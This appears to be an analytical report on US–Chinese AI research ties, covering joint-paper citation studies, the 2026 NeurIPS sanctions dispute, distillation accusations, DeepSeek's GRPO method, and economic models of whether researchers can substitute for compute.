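Company laboratories can make counts of US-Chinese collaboration too low or too high. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among companies by number of papers, with 612, ahead of Alibaba (544) and the rest of Microsoft (407). The list credits Google with only 57, so it is not a general ranking of corporate research, but it shows how productive one American company's laboratory in China has been. If that laboratory's Beijing staff write a paper with Tsinghua researchers, a count by location treats it as entirely Chinese, but if they write one with colleagues near Seattle, it counts as international even though everyone has the same employer. Even a single-author paper can count as a collaboration if the author has posts in both countries, depending on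 how a study handles double affiliations.

Counts of joint papers mainly measure contact among universities and the more open parts of companies. Like the talent counts, they reveal little about the frontier laboratories.

Joint papers show how much collaboration depends on people who have moved between the two countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) compared AI scientists who had published in one country before moving to the other with scientists of similar career length, output and citations who had not moved. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54 per cent of their later papers with someone in the United States, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists who had not moved. For those who had moved from China to the United States, 42 per cent of later papers had a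 co-author in China, compared with 1.5 per cent for those who had stayed.

These ties last a long time. Among people who moved to China, the collaboration rate fell from 57 per cent just after the move to about 36 per cent ten years later, still far above the rate for people who had never worked in America. Among those who moved to the United States, it rose slightly, from 45 to 51 per cent. Some of the early papers must report work that began before the move, but that can't explain the rates a decade later.

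Software that classifies names identified 98.8 per cent of the researchers who moved to the United States, and 96 per cent of those who moved to China, as having Asian ancestry. Collaboration between the countries therefore depends heavily on the group that visa restrictions and investigations affect most. If more Chinese students stay at home for graduate school, fewer people will have colleagues in both countries. Joint papers would then decline slowly even if neither government imposed another rule, because fewer new partnerships would replace those that end.

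### Are joint papers better?

Papers with authors in several countries usually get more citations. Wagner measures citations on a scale where 1 is the world average for papers in the same field and year. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. China's purely domestic papers scored 0.85 in 2018 and reached about 1.01 by 2024–25. But this comparison covers all fields and doesn't adjust for who writes the papers.

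AlShebli and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison for AI, using about 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who by convention usually heads the laboratory, and measured impact by citations in the first two years. They compared each joint paper only with papers from the same year that had the same team size and a last author at the same institution. Joint papers have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones more often come from top institutions, so without this matching the benefits of size and prestige would look like benefits of collaboration.

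Chinese-led papers with American co-authors attracted more citations than the papers they were matched with throughout the period. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference to citations in the first decade but brought a clear advantage in the last five years of the data. The advantage was larger in AI than in the seven other areas of computer science tested, such as databases and computer security. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences.

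Joint papers may do better partly because good researchers choose each other. A famous professor in California can attract the best co-authors in Beijing, and their papers might do just as well if both had stayed with local partners. Matching papers by institution only partly accounts for this, because professors at the same university vary enormously. AlShebli and colleagues therefore also compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author. The advantage remained, especially in recent years, so it does not come only from better laboratory heads taking part in more joint work.

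A professor's paper with a Chinese co-author may still benefit from that co-author being better than the person who would otherwise have filled the place, rather than from anything special about working across the border. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a co-author, who loses a good one either way if the border keeps them out. But it matters for estimating what the two countries would lose. If both researchers could easily find equally good partners at home, cutting the tie would do much less harm than the citation advantage suggests.

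The choice of project is harder to control for. Working across 12 or more time zones is inconvenient, so a professor may save it for promising ideas and give routine ones to local students. The professor's joint papers would then do better even if the collaboration added nothing. Neither form of matching can rule this out, because no database records how promising an idea looked at the start. Joint teams may also prefer fashionable areas of AI, which attract more citations anyway.

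Citations measure attention as well as quality, and a joint paper has an audience in two countries. To check whether researchers were simply citing their compatriots, AlShebli and colleagues repeated the analysis without American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones, and found the same broad pattern. But an American-led paper with a Chinese co-author can still gain citations from that co-author's friends in China under this test. Counting only citations from third countries would be stricter.

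The conference results partly avoid this problem because reviewers at those conferences do not see the authors' names. However, that part of the study compares overall rates for joint and other papers rather than matched pairs, so stronger teams could explain the difference.

Another result makes selection look likely. Papers that Chinese-led teams wrote with Americans had less impact than those they wrote with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada, while American-led teams' papers had the most impact when their partners were in China. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose from a break, though they say the idea needs more research. But American laboratories produced far more of the most cited papers than any other country's, so it would be strange if Chinese teams had less to learn from them than from laboratories in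 each of those five countries. A more natural explanation is that researchers work with different countries on different kinds of projects.

The matching evidence suggests that joint work is often good, but it is weak evidence of how much worse either country's research would be without collaboration. Studies of what happened when governments disrupted existing partnerships provide better evidence of this. The data also end in 2021, before the boom in large language models, and a highly cited paper on image recognition may have done little to bring AGI closer.

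### The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

NeurIPS briefly became an obstacle to joint work in March 2026. On 23 March the foundation that runs the conference published its 2026 handbook, which tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the conference would no longer review or publish papers from institutions subject to American sanctions and trade restrictions. The Chinese companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, and The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also named the chipmaker SMIC.

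American law did not clearly require such a rule. Caixin Global notes that the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were permissible, but that substantially rewriting a sanctioned party's paper, or writing a paper with that party, might not be. On that reading, an American professor who co-authored a paper with a sanctioned company would run a greater legal risk than a conference that reviewed it.

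Chinese organisations reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. The China Association for Science and Technology, a much larger official body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Some researchers in the United States objected as well. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had reviewed for the conference since 2020 but declined to in 2026.

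In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, CAST then stopped accepting applications for grants to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. It also said it would stop recognising papers accepted at NeurIPS that year as representative work. Losing travel grants would hurt students more than company researchers, whose employers can pay for the trip. Without that recognition, a NeurIPS paper could become less useful to academics who need CAST's support.

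The organisers apologised on X the same day and changed the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. They said they had meant to apply only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business. That list is much narrower than the restrictions that had covered Huawei and the others. The broad ban had lasted four days, but The Wire China found that the fallout continued into April.

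If many Chinese researchers followed the federation's call to boycott NeurIPS, the dispute will also distort future measurements of talent and collaboration that rely on the conference. China's share of authors would fall even if nobody had left the field or moved abroad, and joint papers sent to other conferences would not be counted.

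## How do methods cross the border when people do not?

American and Chinese laboratories learn each other's methods from papers, code, downloadable models and the answers that models give to customers. A laboratory with skilled staff and enough chips can use these to reproduce many advances within months. The practical knowledge of how to run very large training jobs is harder to learn this way. In 2025 and 2026 the leading American companies published less and restricted Chinese access to their models, while most Chinese companies kept releasing papers and model weights. American laboratories can therefore usually study a new Chinese method more easily than Chinese laboratories can study a new American one.

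### What each channel carries

A paper describes an idea, the equations behind it and evidence that it worked at some scale. The transformer, the design underlying nearly all of today's language models, reached Chinese laboratories through a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Papers usually leave out the training data and the ideas that failed, and companies can leave out much more. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and cited competition and safety as reasons. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, described the architecture, the training schedule and how the company spread the work over 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek did not release the training data.

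Open weights give other developers a model's abilities but not the method that produced them. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Perplexity did not need to know how to build a reasoning model to do this. But weights do not show what data the developer used or the order of the training steps, so they are of limited help in building a better model from scratch.

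Code fills in some of what papers omit, because a program has to specify every step. ByteDance published verl, a software library for training language models by trial and error. In January 2025, researchers at Berkeley used it to reproduce a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning method for about $30. They had to supply their own chips and practice problems. Code written for a few dozen chips may fail on several thousand.

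Engineers can use a rival's model to find out which tasks it completes, how fast and at what price, and then decide which abilities to work on next. They can also have it write code for their own projects. They cannot see how it was trained, and companies such as OpenAI show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Distillation turns a rival's answers into training data. A developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to give each word of those answers a higher probability. In the version that Google researchers popularised in 2015, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Customers of a closed model normally get only the chosen words, which carry much less information.

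Even so, a model can learn a lot from another model's answers alone. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. One of Alibaba's models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47 per cent. For a model of that size, learning from R1's examples therefore worked better and took less computing power, but it depended on a stronger model having already been built.

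Chinese researchers have openly described learning from American models in this way. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. This kind of distillation transfers selected skills, but not the teacher's full range of abilities or the practice problems and scoring methods that its developer would use to improve the teacher again.

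### The know-how that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people can do but cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins tested it in the early 1970s by studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found that none had built a working laser from written sources alone, and that all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

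Large training runs require a lot of this knowledge. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Engineers have to notice each fault, replace or avoid the broken part and restart without losing much progress. They also have to judge whether a sudden jump in the model's errors will pass or ruin the run. DeepSeek wrote that it never had to return to an earlier saved version while training V3, but a reader who learns this still doesn't know how to do the same.

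Much of the judgement is about which experiments to scale up. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a laboratory can run only a few full-size tests. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of the official training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and smaller experiments. A laboratory that had the final recipe would avoid most of those excluded costs, which is one reason it might pay so much for a rival's senior researcher.

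Tacit knowledge does not stay scarce for ever, though. People can gain it by doing the work, as DeepSeek's staff did, most of them without American experience, and some of it gets written down. The R1 paper describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried without success: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. Many researchers had suspected that o1 relied on one or both, so publishing these failures may have saved other groups months of work. The paper showed only that DeepSeek had failed to make the approaches work at its scale, not that they could never work.

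### From o1 to R1, and back to the United States

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Earlier models usually answered at once, whereas o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it could check its work and try another approach. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The company published charts showing that o1 improved with more of this training and when it spent longer reasoning. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

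The charts still helped rivals by showing that an expensive line of research would succeed. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, along with a full paper and weights that anyone could use, including for distillation. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on the 2024 competition test, about the same as the December version of o1.

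The paper also described an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and the model received no other guidance. Its score on the competition test rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its answers grew longer as it learned to re-examine its steps. R1 itself was first trained on a few thousand worked examples, which made its reasoning easier to read.

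DeepSeek trained both models with a method that it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a cheaper version of one that OpenAI had published in 2017. In OpenAI's version, a second network, called a critic, estimates how well an answer is likely to do, so that training can reward answers that beat expectations. The critic is often as large as the model it assesses, so it takes up a lot of memory. GRPO removes it. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer with the average of the group:

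A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

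American groups quickly adopted both the model and the method. Eight days after R1's release, New York-based Hugging Face began a public project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models, described in a May 2025 paper, from Meta's weights, trained them on R1's answers, and trained the largest further with GRPO. Later in 2025, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained its Olmo 3 models with a modified GRPO that included corrections that researchers in China and Singapore had since published. Researchers in China had thus made an idea from OpenAI more efficient, and American groups were now using their version.

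The Berkeley group found that OpenAI's older method also worked in its small reproduction, so the main benefit of GRPO was probably that it saved memory. It is unclear how much the leading American companies use GRPO, because they seldom publish their training methods. Wider use of DeepSeek's research is easier to see in citations. The Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's authors found that their median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, and attributed part of the increase to how quickly the field had absorbed the company's 2025 papers. The two medians cover different groups of authors, because DeepSeek had credited many more people by the second count.

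### How the channels narrowed

American laboratories had begun to publish less before DeepSeek became famous, as the GPT-4 report shows, but R1 seems to have hastened the change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic and had made approval harder to get. Three months later the newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, an effort that accelerated after DeepSeek's January release, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A six-month delay matters a great deal when a Chinese laboratory is only about half a year behind, because it may have found the method itself before the paper appears.

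Access to models narrowed too. OpenAI blocked users in China from its programming interface in July 2024. Anthropic already did not offer its Claude models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The rule is harder to enforce against customers who hide their identity or buy access through a reseller.

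Distillation became the main dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but objected to rivals distilling Claude secretly and against Anthropic's terms. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress that month, and the White House followed in April. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation. The agencies claimed that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That is a much weaker charge than claiming the government directed them.

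China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges in July and again in September, saying that they lacked a factual and legal basis and that American companies had distilled Chinese models. In the September statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused American companies of imposing unfair geographic restrictions on customers. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* pointed out that the July statement denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called the practice widespread in both countries. These claims can be consistent, but calling the practice widespread makes the denial less convincing.

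The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. Nvidia has used R1, and Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the American start-up Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. But DeepSeek's licence expressly permits distillation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The comparison is therefore a reply to the complaint that distillation is wrong in itself, which Anthropic doesn't make, but not to the complaint about consent. Many people also accuse American companies of training on others' work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted.

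Outsiders have confirmed much less than the companies and agencies allege. Published papers prove that some Chinese researchers, including Alibaba's, trained models on the outputs of American models, but not that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that a particular flagship model depended on such outputs. Evidence about who controlled the accounts comes mainly from the American companies' own records, which they have not opened to independent checks. One of the researchers who found possible traces of rival models' reasoning in some open-weight models told The Stack that they had "no proof".

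The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Sixteen million is 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models from R1, so it could support a great deal of training. But some exchanges may have been failed attempts, repeated questions or engineers getting help with ordinary code. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

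The case of Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to connect suspicious activity to a finished model. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said the activity began on 1 July and was especially heavy on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, so most of that activity came too late to have shaped the released model. The company could have used earlier outputs, or planned to use the later ones for another model. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. A week after the release, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also said that evidence for the claims was lacking.

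American companies have since made distillation harder. In October, Anthropic estimated from early results that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. The security agencies also suggested that companies should secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A researcher who relied on those answers could publish faulty results.

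Chinese weights, by contrast, remained widely available, and in its September statement China's Commerce Ministry still said that the country encouraged open source and sharing. But once customers will pay for access, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep more of their best models private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. The United States could also cut off access to Chinese open models. After officials threatened sanctions in July, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to do so, according to the ministry.

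### What a short lag reveals

A lag of a few months could come from copying, independent discovery, a shortage of chips or all three. The length of the lag is not enough to identify the cause, but each cause leaves different evidence.

If a trailing lab depends on a rival's outputs, its progress should slow when it loses access to them. Its models should also do best on skills that show up in short answers and worst on those that need long practice in a working environment. Shared peculiarities, such as the same unusual mistakes, would be weak evidence, because a model can unintentionally pick up another's habits from the large amount of AI-written text on the internet. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but denied having deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning.

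If a lab discovered a method independently, it should have dated work from before its rival's announcement, and other groups should be able to reproduce the result without the rival's outputs. R1 does well on both counts. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, and several groups reproduced the effect of R1-Zero's training at smaller scale. Moonshot also released a reasoning model with a similarly simple recipe, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. None of this rules out some distillation by either company, but it shows that they did not need o1's hidden reasoning to achieve most of their results. OpenAI still made an important contribution by showing that the approach worked.

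A shortage of chips should cause the longest delays in the largest training runs. R1 offers a rough check. It appeared 130 days after the preview of o1, and DeepSeek later reported that the main reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips. Those runs took less than 12 days in total, or about 9 per cent of the lag, so they were too short to explain much of it. More chips could still have sped up the company's experiments and the pretraining of V3, the base model, which took nearly two months.

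MOFCOM argues that Chinese models' release dates are too close to those of American frontier models for the distillation charge to be true. The timing is evidence against a claim that a Chinese company waited for one particular American model and then copied it, but a developer can also distill an older American model and add the results in the last weeks of training. American officials infer too much if they treat the narrow gap between Chinese and American models as evidence of copying in itself. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The public evidence better supports their view, because R1's published method works when others try it.

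Events in late 2026 offer a better test, because Chinese companies began to lose access to both the outputs of American models and American chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan said that blocking distillation would soon slow post-training, the stage in which developers refine an existing model. He expected limits on rented computing power to slow pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

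Early results do not neatly fit Chan's expectation that safeguards against distillation will slow updates first. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a new flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Yet on 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model. The company says a new design lets it match models about three times as large. If that is true, Zhipu can still improve its models with much less access to the outputs of American models.

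The delay to GLM-5.5 is also hard to interpret because the American rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, while Zhipu was still trying to finish the model. The same source thought the rule could push the release into 2027. It would be better to compare companies that lost different things. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do. If those two fall behind while Zhipu and DeepSeek keep up, a shortage of chips is the likelier cause. If all four slow down together, especially on skills they could previously learn from American models' outputs, losing access to those outputs would explain more of the slowdown.

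### Does openness help the leader or the follower?

The follower has more to learn, so it would normally gain more if both sides shared everything. Suppose a laboratory has to test ten ideas to find one that works. A rival that reads about the successful idea needs one test instead of ten. The leader makes more of the early discoveries, so it pays for more of the failures that others then avoid. Anthropic made a version of this argument in a letter to American lawmakers, reported by Lawfare. It said that distillation campaigns turn American research spending into a "massive subsidy" for geopolitical competitors.

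A leader with far more computing power can often do more with a published idea than a follower can. DeepSeek was short of chips, so it had to find ways to save memory. An American laboratory that adopts one of these methods can train a larger model or run more experiments with the chips it already has. The leader benefits even more when only the follower publishes. Researchers at OpenAI could read the R1 paper in January 2025, but OpenAI had not published an equivalent paper on o1. In methods, at least, the current mix of closed American laboratories and open Chinese ones probably favours the Americans.

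Chinese companies have reasons to publish anyway. Open weights bring them users and a reputation that helps with recruitment, and outsiders find faults in the models and build tools for them for free. Others can also run the models on their own chips, which helps a company that has too few to serve its customers. Some American critics see a strategy in this. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a report warning that open weights and low prices spread Chinese systems and make other countries dependent on them. A business that needs future versions does depend on the developer, but less than it would on a closed service, because nobody can take back weights it has already downloaded.

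Distillation may hurt the leader's income more than its technical lead. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that those who distil American models cannot reproduce their full capabilities but can sell similar products for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Sales help pay for further research, so a cheaper copy could slow the leader without matching it. The effect is hard to measure, since Chinese models would compete on price even without distillation.

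Relying too much on distillation is also a risk for the follower. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned in the same paper that it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A student model can improve beyond its teacher through further training by reinforcement learning, but its developer needs its own training problems, scoring methods and experience. DeepSeek had these when o1 appeared, so it could learn from a few charts even though o1's chain of reasoning was hidden.

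## Do more researchers speed up progress when computing power is limited?

More researchers speed up AI progress, but they add less when they have too few chips to test their ideas. The size of this effect depends on how well clever ideas and small experiments can replace large experiments, and published estimates range from very well to hardly at all. China has slightly more leading researchers than the United States by the conference counts, but its laboratories have perhaps a sixteenth of the computing power. If extra researchers cannot easily make up for a lack of chips, China would gain much more from doubling its chips than from doubling its researchers. AI systems that do research make chips even more valuable, because these systems run on chips.

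### A model of research

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^φ · E^λ.

A is the efficiency of algorithms. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast algorithms improve.

The exponent λ reflects duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the improvement by only 1.41, perhaps because two teams spend the same month on the same idea.

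The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder because the easy ideas have been taken, and if it is positive, past discoveries help. But φ has to reach 1 before constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress in them has needed more and more research.

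When φ is below 1, doubling a country's research effort speeds up its progress temporarily. Progress then returns to its old rate, but algorithms stay better than they would have been by a factor of 2^(λ/(1 − φ)). Economists call the exponent λ/(1 − φ) the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, doubling research effort eventually puts a country about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

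### Researchers against chips

Research effort combines researchers (L) and research compute (K), the computing power used for experiments. A common formula, with equal weights on the two, is

E = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and the number of researchers, L, doubles while the number of chips, K, stays the same. If researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, E is the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5. If σ is 1, E is the square root of L × K, or about 1.41. If σ is 0.5, E is about 1.33. If research needs researchers and chips in fixed proportion, E stays at 1 because the new researchers have no chips for their experiments.

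The choice of σ matters much more when one input is already scarce. The table shows a country with 1.2 times as many researchers as its rival and a sixteenth as much research compute, which is roughly China's position. The rival's researchers and compute are both set to 1.

| How well researchers replace chips | Country's effort (rival = 1) | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from doubling chips |
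|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.63 | 95% | 5% |
| σ = 1 | 0.27 | 41% | 41% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 3% | 91% |
| Not at all (fixed proportion) | 0.06 | 0% | 100% |

If researchers could substitute perfectly for chips, export controls on chips would do little lasting harm, because the country could train more researchers instead. At σ = 1, it would need 16 times as many researchers to offset having a sixteenth of the chips. At σ = 0.5, no number of researchers would be enough, and most of the extra researchers would contribute little until more chips arrived.

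Equal weights probably overstate researchers' contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of what a leading laboratory spends on research. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, that share is also the weight on compute when σ is 1. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise effort by 26 per cent, rather than the 41 per cent implied by equal weights.

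### Why the estimates conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, they must have found it a good substitute for people. With this reasoning, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

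But models were also growing, and an experiment large enough to guide the design of a 2016 model might be useless for a 2024 one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. They divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. Chips had become cheaper, but the cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments must grow together.

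The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments is the same every year, even though this number is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

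Later figures also suggest that a third is far too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that training released models took only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the company never released. The wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if each company's true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

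*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers a σ of about 0.83, at which even unlimited superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the ratio of researchers to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models.

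In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten.

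They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer needed about eight times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that its advantage was more than 300-fold for the training runs of 2023. In their reconstruction, 88 per cent of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped large models more than small ones.

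A laboratory with few chips would therefore get less from the same published idea. It might also overlook a good idea that looks unimpressive in small tests. But a moderate gap in compute has a limited effect. Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates imply that a laboratory with a tenth of another's compute still gets a little under half as much efficiency gain from the transformer. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so this estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out the reasoning methods that drove much of the progress after 2023.

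Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power could slow the improvement of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building them. If so, researchers with fewer chips might look for and find methods that work well at smaller scale.

Newer reviews have not resolved the question. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. The most useful test would be to give research teams random amounts of computing power and compare what they discover, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

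### Who is limiting China's supply of chips?

By late 2026 Beijing as well as Washington was keeping advanced AI chips out of China.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Saif Khan, a former White House official, estimated that the rule would allow about two million H200s, as much computing power as a typical leading American company then owned, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

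The US government approved the delivery of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account that cites figures from a congressional committee. Far fewer arrived. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why.

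Beijing's limits may hurt research less than other uses. In January, The Information reported that officials would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as for development laboratories and university research. If officials kept to that, the shortage would mainly affect companies that wanted the chips to serve customers.

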